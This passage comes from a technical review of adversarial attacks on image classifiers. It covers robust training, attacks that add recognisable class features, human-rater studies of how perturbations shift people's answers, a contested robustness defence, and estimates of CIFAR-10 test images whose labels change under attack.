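Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the class. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 gave weight only to a few strongly correlated pixels. A linear classifier's gradient is proportional to its weights, so an attack on the standard version changes pixels all over the image, while an attack on the robust version changes only the few strongly correlated ones.

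One of the accuracy figures for this experiment must be wrong. The paper reports that the robust classifier is 70.05% accurate on clean test digits and 74.65% accurate under attack, but an attacker can always leave a digit unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot be higher than clean accuracy. The pattern in the weights doesn't depend on either figure.

A neural network's gradient differs from image to image, so the linear case carries over only approximately. Helland and VanHoudnos derive the approximation. Write gᵢ for the i-th entry of the gradient ∇ₓL. For a small perturbation,

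L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

If each δᵢ can be at most ε in size, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ. The attack then adds ε·Σ|gᵢ| to the loss, and adversarial training approximately minimises

L(θ, x, y) + ε·Σ|gᵢ|

The extra term penalises the network for its sensitivity to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A faint dependence on thousands of values that each carry very little information about the class now adds more to the penalty than it takes off the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss still rewards telling the classes apart, so the network keeps the dependencies that carry the most information relative to the penalty they add. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that this combination makes attacks recognisable, because the ordinary loss orients the boundary between classes and the penalty makes the network's output change smoothly, so that an attack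 following the gradient doesn't get stuck in meaningless patterns.

### Large budgets on photographs

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with small budgets and then attacked them with much larger ones, so that the changes would be visible.

| Images | Norm | Training budget | Budget for the visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 0.125 (about 32/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
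| Restricted ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.005 | 0.25 (about 64/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 1 | 40 |

This untargeted attack produced noisy versions of the original photographs on standard networks, but images with prominent features of another class on robust ones. The researchers write that people can often perceive the latter as members of that other class. They add that perturbations this large can truly change an image's class, so training against them would be impossible. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 length of 19, less than half the 40 allowed here.

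They then mixed each photograph x with its attacked version x + δ in varying proportions, producing images x + tδ with t running from 0 to 1. For robust networks, the sequence looks like a smooth, plausible change from one class to another. Until then, researchers had mostly produced such sequences with image generators.

Raters could label the mixtures in a sequence like this to estimate ε*(x). The smallest t at which they name the new class, multiplied by the size of δ, would be an upper bound on it. The bound would probably be loose, because the attack chose δ for the full budget and a fresh attack at the smaller size might find a more effective perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues did not collect such labels.

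### Generating pictures with a classifier

If following a robust classifier's gradient adds features of a class, an attack can generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from a blurry random image with the average colours and layout of the chosen class, then ran targeted PGD towards that class. Their robust ImageNet network was only 45% accurate, but the method produced recognisable pictures for many of the 1,000 classes. They showed randomly selected examples, which are better evidence than hand-picked ones.

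The pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues did well on one numerical score and badly on another. The Inception Score depends on how confidently a separate network assigns each picture to a class. On ImageNet their pictures scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the scoring network is likely to be overconfident about them. A second network's answer is therefore weak evidence that a person would recognise the class.

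The method also adds whatever the classifier associates with a class, which may not be the object itself. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras with an L-infinity-robust classifier, the images did not change meaningfully, and they suggest that such classifiers can rely on backgrounds. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that attacks aimed at the CIFAR-10 class "horse" often added a rider as well, since roughly 20% of the training images of horses include one.

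Attacks can also add recognisable features to images when a classifier has been made robust without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many copies of an image with random noise added. They attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with an L2 budget of 40, choosing starting photographs and target classes at random. The attack added features of the target class, as it did on an adversarially trained network, but produced only grain on an ordinary network.

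When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, the attack tended to produce a single instance of the target. At 0.25, it scattered fragments across the picture. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence. For example, a generated solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

Later methods use this property to make images. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a classifier adversarially trained against small perturbations, which remains accurate on ordinary photographs and still has structured gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers a diffusion model with a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one and reports better images.

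### Recognisability does not simply rise with robustness

Researchers call a classifier's gradients perceptually aligned when they look meaningful to people, for instance because they follow an object's outlines or add features of the target class. Two studies found that more robust models do not always have better-aligned gradients.

Helland and VanHoudnos trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and ran two tests. The first measured robust accuracy at budgets from 0 to 50/255, using PGD with 50 steps and up to ten restarts. The second started from random noise and ran targeted PGD for 2,048 steps with no limit on the size of the change. They then described how the resulting images looked.

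| Training | Robustness | Pictures, as the researchers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Falls to zero at small budgets | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Distillation, which retrains a network on smoothed predictions | Falls to zero at small budgets | Interesting patterns, mostly insufficient to identify the class |
| Penalties that approximate adversarial training | In between | Recognisable parts, such as tyres, antlers and masts |
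| Adversarial training with one-step attacks or PGD | High | Recognisable, with an especially clear dog, deer and truck |
| TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's predictions | Highest | Less recognisable than with one-step attacks or PGD |

TRADES produced the most robust network but not the most recognisable pictures. When Helland and VanHoudnos raised the weight of its penalty from 6 to 10,000, the network classified every image as a ship. The gradients of such a constant classifier are close to zero and meaningless.

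*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a numerical measure. It compares each classifier's gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the match was best for models of intermediate robustness and poor for models with very little or too much robustness. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust models lost accuracy and alignment. This fits the digit results, in which networks trained with large perturbation budgets agreed less with people. The measure doesn't require researchers to judge the images by eye, but it is still a stand-in for human judgement.

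### CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255

Addepalli and colleagues describe how attacked CIFAR-10 images change with the L-infinity budget:

- **8/255:** the attacked images look like the originals, and the researchers treat every image within this budget as keeping its label.
- **16/255:** the result depends on the attack. Some images look unchanged, while others look partly like another class. In one example, an attack on a robust model makes a frog look partly like a deer.
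- **32/255:** the changes are plainly visible and in many cases give the image another class. The researchers conclude that robustness at this budget has no practical relevance.

For SVHN, the house-number photographs, they put the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255, because many of those images have low contrast.

These descriptions are the researchers' judgements, and the one for 8/255 is stated too confidently. The EPFL lecture audience reportedly relabelled two images attacked within that budget, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. An attacked image can look much like the original and still no longer fit its label if the original was ambiguous.

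Addepalli and colleagues also offer indirect evidence. Raising the budget for PGD adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on clean images from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute the drop to a conflict in training, which forces the network to call a picture a frog when it looks partly like a deer. That may be part of the reason, but accuracy also falls at budgets too small to change any label. Tsipras and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy fell from 92.20% to 89.64% with a training budget of 2/255, and to 79.57% with 8/255. Such losses can occur without any label changes, as in the toy task, where robust training gives up weak features that help with accuracy. The drop at 16/255 therefore doesn't show how many labels change at that budget.

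### Equally large attacks that leave the class alone

The attacks that add features of another class are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network and can compute its gradients. Other attacks only query the network and observe its output. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the loss, for up to 5,000 queries. RayS uses 10,000 queries to search for the direction in which the smallest change flips the network's answer. Addepalli and colleagues find that both produce images that still look like their original class at perturbation budgets where white-box attacks on the same kind of model change the apparent class.

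This difference is useful for evaluation because a robust model's mistakes on images that still look the same are genuine errors. At a budget of 16/255, a network trained with PGD at 8/255 kept 15.77% accuracy under a strong white-box attack and 26.47% under Square. Some of the 11-point gap may come from images that the white-box attack moved into another class, and the rest from genuine errors that Square missed because it searches less effectively. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

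The toy task doesn't explain why random-search attacks succeed on robust models. Its robust classifier uses only x₁, so an attack can succeed only by pushing x₁ past zero, however the attacker finds the perturbation. If Square fools a real robust model with a picture that still looks the same, the model must depend partly on features that people don't use. Real robust models lie between the toy task's two classifiers.

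Square and PGD both search for perturbations that raise the loss, so a long enough random search could find the same class features that PGD finds. With a few thousand queries, Square usually finds another kind of perturbation first. Addepalli and colleagues reason that images from Square keep their class because the attack doesn't use gradients, but this is too strong as a general rule.

The researchers also report that perturbations that change the class follow the shapes in the picture, whereas those that preserve it look unrelated to the picture. LPIPS could separate the two groups when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used an ordinary one. For this test, they counted attacks on a robust model as class-changing and attacks on an ordinary model as class-preserving. The test therefore shows that LPIPS can separate attacks by the kind of model they came from, but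 not how many of the pictures had actually changed class.

### From recognisable features to a new label

A picture can have features of a deer without people labeling it a deer. The frog may still be visible, so some people answer "frog", others "deer", and others that they can't tell. Under the 70% rule, such a picture has no label.

The researchers also knew which class the attack was aiming for, which could bias their judgment of the pictures. Helland and VanHoudnos acknowledge this problem, describing some of the ordinary network's pictures, including a bird and a boat, as identifiable only in retrospect by someone who knows the target. The same problem arose with the digits edited by hand at a budget of 0.3, where raters mostly disagreed with the researcher who had made them. Selecting pictures at random, as Santurkar and Kaur did, prevents researchers from showing only their best ones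 but doesn't remove this bias.

Attacks on robust models are therefore a good way to find perturbations that might change the label people give an image. Human raters then have to judge which ones do, as they did in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on photographs.

### Recognisable attacks as evidence of robustness

In 2024 the same kind of picture became evidence in a dispute about a new defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: if attacks on a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will also be robust. Their defence feeds the network several copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. It then combines class scores from many of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax:

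1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no single layer dominates.
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers from all the scores for that class, so that no class wins because of one extreme layer.
3. For each class, take a middle-ranking score, such as the third highest, as the final score.

The researchers reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255 and without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also produced recognisable images of the target classes. This made the result more believable, because it suggested that the model's gradients were useful to an attacker. A common reason for false claims of robustness is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist nearby.

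In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that gradient masking was present anyway. They rebuilt the model's final layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of images. They then trained the defence with its published code and attacked it in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

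| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against a version that averages the layers' scores, transferred to the defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
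| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average removed the step that hid useful gradients, and the perturbations found this way also worked against the full defence. The starting accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger, longer-trained models used in their paper.

The first version of this re-evaluation contained a serious error, which Stanislav Fort documents in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each round of the attack started from the previous round's output and allowed a further 8/255, so the total perturbation reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could have reached 160/255 after twenty. Addepalli and colleagues report that 32/255 is enough to change the class of many CIFAR-10 images, so the near-zero accuracy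 in that version was weak evidence about how robust the defence is. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table shows their later results.

Fort also argues in his reply that some successful attacks are not failures of the model, because the perturbation changed what people see. This is true of any image whose label did change, but it would have to be true of a great many images for the original claim to hold. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attacks caused errors on about 51 more images out of 100 than AutoAttack did, five times the share of label changes that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues published are clearly meaningful, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, and others are not. In Fort's preliminary test with the budget enforced correctly, a stronger model scored a little over 20% on CIFAR-100, less than half of the 48%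 that he and Lakshminarayanan had reported.

The hypothesis fails as a general rule because the few perturbations an attack finds don't show what every perturbation in the budget would do. A model can have gradients that lead to a recognisable dog and still be fooled by faint, meaningless perturbations nearby. Whether an attack produces a recognisable picture also depends on how it builds the perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that writing an attack as a sum of changes at several resolutions produces recognisable pictures even from ordinary pretrained classifiers, which are not robust. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier defence, ME-Net, that had interpretable gradients but little robustness against attacks adapted to it.

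Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that these models were significantly more robust. They also used the same objective to improve adversarial training. However, the two broken defences had aligned gradients without being robust, so alignment doesn't guarantee robustness.

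## How people's answers shift as the budget grows on natural photographs

Gaziv and colleagues used ordinary and robust models to perturb photographs at budgets from almost zero upwards, then asked people what each picture showed. They could therefore measure how people's answers changed as the budget grew, whereas most earlier user studies tested only one budget.

### Four guide models and 119 raters

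The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels, and showed nine kinds of animal. At each budget, the researchers made nine perturbed versions of each photograph. One pushed a network away from the right answer, and the other eight each pushed it towards a different wrong animal. The L2 budgets ran from 0.1 to 50, and most of the analysis covers budgets up to 30, or about 20/255 per value.

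The guide model is the network whose gradients shape the perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They also trained a second copy of each version from a different random start and tested it on the finished images. The second copy gives a fairer comparison with people than the guide does, because an attack works best on the network that supplied the gradients, and nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system.

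The raters were 119 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a screening task. In each trial, an image about 6 centimetres wide at arm's length appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine animal buttons in random positions. Raters had no time limit for answering. Each session had 100 main trials, 20 unaltered photographs (ten of them as a warm-up), and ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle as attention checks.

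The circles and triangles gave an estimate of γ (gamma), the rate at which a rater answers at random. If p′ is the share of answers that a rater gave to some category, the corrected share is

p = (p′ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The correction raises an observed 55% to 60% for a rater who lapses on a tenth of trials. It changed little overall, since the average lapse rate was 4.9% and the median was zero. The correction does not remove guesses by attentive people who cannot make out the animal in a perturbed photograph, because they can still recognise a blue triangle and so are not counted as lapsing.

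### From almost no effect to 90%

People chose the wrong animal for 11.6% of unaltered photographs. With random noise of length up to 30, they did so for 13.4%, a difference within the margin of error, according to the supplement to the conference version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). This result is the basis for treating 30 as a length that people should tolerate.

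Perturbations from the ordinary guide also had little effect over that range. With the guide trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers at length 30 no longer named the original animal. The guide trained at 1 was less effective, and the guide trained at 10 disrupted fewer answers at each length than the one trained at 3. The best guide therefore had intermediate robustness. Similarly, classifiers of intermediate robustness have the gradients that best match the dataset.

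Changing people's answers took longer perturbations than changing the networks' answers. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as long to change the same share of answers from people as from the second copy of the robust network. A perturbation just long enough to change that network's answer would therefore usually leave people's answers unchanged, and the network's new answer would be a real error. The factor of two applies to one network design trained at one budget, and a more robust network could narrow the gap or reverse it.

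In the targeted experiment, people chose the target animal about 60% of the time when the perturbation had length 30. As a comparison, Gaziv and colleagues mixed in a random photograph of the target animal until the change reached the same length. Mixing had no effect on people's answers at any length up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of length 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between them.

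An average of 60% means that at least a fifth of the pictures had a majority for the target. Pictures without one contribute at most 50% each, and 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. Any new class counts for ε\*(x), so a photograph needs only one successful target out of eight. By a majority rule, ε\*(x) is therefore at most 30 for at least a fifth of the photographs, and probably for many more. This calculation takes the forced-choice answers at face value and treats them as typical of people in general, although some pictures had only two raters.

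### The budget at which answers begin to move

For robustness tests, the low end of the curve matters more than the 90% at the top, because an ImageNet perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full RobustBench budget of 4/255 has an L2 length of 6.1, a fifth of 30.

Gaziv and colleagues plot the curves in charts, and their text gives only one measure of where the curves start to rise: for each guide, the budget at which people first chose the target more than 10% of the time. On unaltered photographs, 11.6% of answers were wrong, spread over eight animals at an average of about 1.5% each, so 10% is a clear increase.

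| Source of the perturbation | Score |
|---|---|
| Robust guide, trained at 3 | 9 |
| Robust guide, trained at 10 | 11 |
| Mixing in a photograph of the target | 47 |
| Robust guide, trained at 1 | 196 |
| Ordinary guide | never reaches 10% |

The unit of these scores is unclear. The paper describes looking for the threshold at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 30. Scores of 47 and 196 are too large to be L2 lengths in that range, and 196 is also too large to be a position among the 100 points.

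- **As a length:** a score of 9 is about 6/255 per value, between the customary 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255.
- **As a position:** a score of 9 is a length of about 2.5, or less than 2/255 per value, well inside the ImageNet budget.

The first interpretation fits the other results better. If 47 were a position, mixing would have begun to work at a length of about 14, but the researchers report no effect up to 30. Gaziv and colleagues have published the perturbed images and the anonymised answers, so anyone could recompute the threshold to find out which interpretation is right.

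Even with a definite threshold, we would know little about how many labels had changed. Suppose raters picked the target 10% of the time, averaged over eight targets per photograph. This could mean that 80% of the photographs had a new label, if one target always worked on each of those and no other target ever worked on any photograph. It could also mean that none did, if one rater in ten picked the target for every picture. Distinguishing these cases would require grouping the answers by photograph and recruiting many more than two raters for each.

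### Other photographs and other animals

Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted test at length 30 with other starting images, using the guide trained at 3.

| Starting image | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

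The effect doesn't depend on photographs like those the guide trained on. Random noise gave the highest rate, perhaps because the original has no animal to compete with the new one. But noise has no original label to change, so this row gives no information about ε\*(x). The researchers also note that some of the pictures made from noise weren't convincing.

They also targeted animals outside the nine categories, including a koala, an octopus and a zebra. For these, the attack used the network's average internal activations over 60 photographs of the new animal, rather than a class score. People still tended to pick the intended animal, though less often on average.

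In another test, the attack aimed at two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird. A perfect result would split the answers evenly between them, and the researchers report that the guide often came close to combining both in one recognisable picture. Under the 70% rule, such a picture has no label, even if people clearly see both animals in it.

Gaziv and colleagues only inspected the L-infinity images by eye. They judged the effects comparable, but found that guide models trained with an L-infinity budget were much weaker. The experiment therefore did not measure how people's answers change as the budget grows in L-infinity, the norm that most robustness tests use.

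### What the forced choice leaves open

The 60% rate for a prescribed target is much better evidence than the 90% disruption rate, which guessing alone could produce, but guesses can also favour the target. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, studied images that fool ordinary networks. Earlier work had reported that people tend to agree with the network's labels for such images, but they found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of answers. When they controlled for this, agreement fell to near chance.

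The same could happen with nine animals. Someone who sees an unidentifiable shape with a green, mottled texture might reasonably press "frog". Such guesses probably don't account for the whole effect, since a robust guide adds more than colour, but a "none of these" button would have measured their contribution.

The perturbations also had a length of 30, while the best guide was trained to give stable answers only up to a length of 3. At 30, the guide's gradients only roughly predict what people will see, so shorter perturbations may work equally well. Failures are also harder to interpret. If a picture still looks like a fish, the guide may have chosen a poor perturbation.

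### Hurried viewers and larger changes

Five years earlier, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on ordinary networks carry over to people. They attacked ten networks together, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They placed a layer in front of each network to blur the image away from the centre, as the eye does.

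Thirty-eight people viewed images in a darkened room. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupt further visual processing. People then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The L-infinity size of the perturbation was 32/255. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture.

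Most participants did worse with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 on pets, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. According to a later analysis of the same experiment, the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Another condition used a slightly larger perturbation of 40/255 and offered only wrong answers. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog when shown an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups. Damage to the image alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbation must carry some information about the target that people can use.

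The effect was small even though the budget, 32/255 on every value, was more than one and a half times as large per value as the L2 length of 30 in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. The choice of guide probably explains most of the difference in effect.

### Unhurried viewers and smaller changes

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and cut the budget to 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. A person saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?". The original might show an omelette, so neither version was a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in what the two versions were:

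- One version was more typical of the photograph's own class and the other less typical, according to the networks.
- One moved towards a new class and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- One moved towards a new class and the other towards a different new class.

The third design used two questions about the same pair of pictures, such as which looks more like a cat and which looks more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, which rules out the explanation that they simply pick the more distorted picture.

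Averaged over budgets, people picked the version that the networks favoured about 53% to 57% of the time, and the bias grew with the budget. In the third design, people picked that version 52% of the time at 2/255, whereas a network not used in the attack followed the perturbation 85.3% of the time. A bias of two points above chance is detectable only because the experiment was large. If each person's 96 real trials were split evenly among four budgets, 389 people gave about 9,300 answers at each budget, with a standard error of about half a point.

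This is the smallest budget at which any of these studies found a reliable effect on people's answers, and it is below the usual budgets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But people were asked about resemblance, not class. In a separate test with single images, people made few classification errors even at 16/255. So at 16/255, perturbations from ordinary networks change which picture people find more cat-like but almost never change the label they give.

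Veerabadran and colleagues also compared 16/255 perturbations guided by convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with perturbations guided by self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts of an image directly. When shown one picture of each kind, people preferred the one from the self-attention networks by 10 to 13 points. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph. The networks were not adversarially trained, so robust training may not be the only way to produce perturbations that mean something to people.

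### Perturbations that make animals easier to recognise

If perturbations guided by robust networks add features that people use, the same method should also be able to strengthen features of the original class. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with Gaziv and colleagues' study, tested this by raising the network's score for the correct animal instead of lowering it.

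In one study, 62 people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions changed by an L2 length of 20, and the gains were larger for photographs that a neural network had rated as difficult. Three standard tools for improving contrast, lighting and colour had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the images by larger average L2 lengths of 26, 43 and 106.

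A second set of experiments makes it unlikely that the gain comes from arbitrary marks that people learn to link with a class during a session. People learned to tell four species of moth apart, some from ordinary photographs and some from photographs with perturbations that started at a length of 8 and faded out during training. On a test with unaltered photographs, the group trained with perturbations scored 58% and the other group 47%, while guessing would score 25%. With four kinds of skin lesion, the scores were 45% and 38%. Features that help people classify unaltered photographs must belong to the classes themselves, at least as they appear in the dataset.

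In one enhanced photograph of an antelope, the attack blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind it. Enhanced moles tended to look like smooth blobs, which makes them easier to tell from melanomas but hides how much real moles vary.

The table lists the main results. The two L2 budgets apply to images of about the same size as the L-infinity ones.

| Study | Guide | Budget | Viewing time | Result |
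|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust | L2 of 30 | 200 ms | 90% leave the original class; 60% choose a prescribed target |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ordinary, ten together | 32/255 | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | Errors rise by 4 to 9 points over the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Ordinary, six together | 2/255 | Unlimited | 52% pick the predicted picture of a pair; chance is 50% |
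| Talbot and colleagues | Robust, towards the correct class | L2 of 20 | 17 ms | Accuracy rises from 75% to 84% |

### Pictures made to lie between two classes

How much people's answers shift also depends on the original photograph. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already looks a little like a dog. In their judgement, a perturbation of only 8/255 makes it look more like a dog, even when viewed for a long time. They left this picture out of the experiment, but it suggests that ε\*(x) may be small for photographs near the boundary between two classes.

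Recent studies make such pictures deliberately. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used an image generator that works from text. They blended the generator's numerical codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions α from 0.3 to 0.7 and asked people which animal each of 300 pictures showed. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers:

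P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − α₀)])

Here α₀ is the blend at which half the answers are "rabbit", and β is the steepness of the change. Near the boundary, a picture's label depends on the rule for counting answers. Under a 70% rule, a picture is labeled "rabbit" only when α is at least 0.85/β above α₀, and "duck" only when it is at least that far below. Pictures in between have no label, and a shallower curve widens that band.

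People's α₀ was closer to 0.5 than that of the eight ImageNet classifiers tested, which switched to "rabbit" at a lower α. The classifiers generally changed their answers more sharply than people did. Being closer to 0.5 does not make people more correct, because the halfway point is defined by the generator's text codes and need not be the true boundary. The study does not measure pixel distances, so it cannot give values of ε\*(x). Its curve would still be a good way to estimate them if the length of the perturbation replaced α.

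Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, steered an image generator so that two classifiers would disagree, one labelling a digit 3 and the other labelling it 7, for example. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

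The researchers counted a picture as a successful split if each digit also got at least 10% of the answers. With about six answers per picture, one dissenting vote is enough, so some of these splits may be due to inattention. They report similar results for photographs based on ImageNet, and found it easier to divide people's answers on these than on digits.

Some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between people. Wei and colleagues found that a network adjusted to one participant's earlier answers predicted that person's later answers about 5 points better than a network adjusted to the whole group. Accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 participants. In a second experiment, with 18 people in pairs, the researchers made pictures meant to push the two members of each pair towards different digits. These pictures split the pairs only about 3 points more often than the earlier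 ones had, but when a pair did split, each person chose the intended digit about 12 points more often.

A follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), used faces near the boundary between emotions such as fear and surprise, and people's answers again varied considerably. A single human label near a boundary may therefore combine the answers of two groups of people who each see the picture consistently. ε\*(x) can be small for one group and larger for the other.

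### A mistake by the viewer or a change in the picture

When hurried viewers call a perturbed picture of a spider a snake, either they have made a mistake or the picture has become a picture of a snake. If the correct label is whatever people answer, they cannot be mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues therefore refused to define an adversarial example as a departure from human judgement, since that definition would make it impossible to create one for people. They compare the case with picking out prime numbers, where the right answer doesn't depend on what hurried people say.

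An altered photograph has no independently correct label. The researchers therefore used the label that people give the original, assuming that the perturbation was too small to change the class. Under that assumption, a person who gives the altered photograph a different label has made an error, but whether the perturbation changed the class is the point in dispute.

Longer viewing time can test whether a changed answer is a mistake without relying on the original label. If people name a new animal when hurried but the original animal when they have plenty of time, their hurried answer was a mistake by their own standard. If they still name the new animal, the human label has changed.

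Elsayed and colleagues believe their images led hurried viewers to make mistakes, and invite readers to check by looking at the pictures. They offer little direct evidence. They highlight a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake, and compare those answers with an email survey of 13 people who could look for as long as they wanted.

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. Errors were 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. More than 86% of the answers still named the original animal, so most of the pictures had kept their label, and any errors people made on those pictures when hurried were mistakes. But the gap of 4.6 points is within the 4 to 9 points found with brief viewing, so extra time did not clearly shrink it. The researchers suggest that the perturbation may cover parts of the image that people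 need. A few photographs may also have changed class, and average error rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The robust guide's perturbations held up better when people had more time. In their supplement, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds at an L2 length of 20. Disruption was about the same at 800 milliseconds as at 200, and at most modestly higher at the shortest times. This favours a real change of label, because mistakes caused by haste should become rarer with more time. It is not conclusive, because even the longest viewing ended after 800 milliseconds. The check also covered only the untargeted images, so we can't tell from it whether people who look longer see a new animal or no recognisable animal.

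Unlimited viewing is also an imperfect standard, because a person with enough time may work out that someone has altered the picture and report what the photograph used to show. Someone who says "a fish that has been made to look like a dog" has understood the picture, but their answer could count for either class. Raters would need separate questions about what the picture looks like now and what it showed before.

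The considered judgement of people who see only the altered picture is a fairer test of a classifier that also sees only that picture. Robust accuracy instead scores answers against the original label. This makes sense when the real object is what counts, since a stop sign remains a stop sign when its image is altered, and a driver who misreads it is wrong. But with no limit on the alteration, this standard would require a classifier to answer "goldfinch" after someone has replaced the bird with a pineapple, when nothing in the pixels would justify that answer.

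By that standard, the small biases at 2/255 need not be errors. If the perturbation makes one of two omelettes look slightly more like a cat, a person who picks it as the more cat-like one has answered correctly.

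## Test images that lose their label in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory counted the attacked CIFAR-10 test images that no longer fit their original label. They had just trained the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of the time and wanted to know why it still failed on about a quarter of the test images.

### The classifier behind the images

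The classifier is a WideResNet, the network design that most leading CIFAR-10 models use, with 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million images, with about seven generated images for every real photograph. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it classified 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly (73.71%) and 2,629 incorrectly. The previous leader's accuracy was 71.07%.

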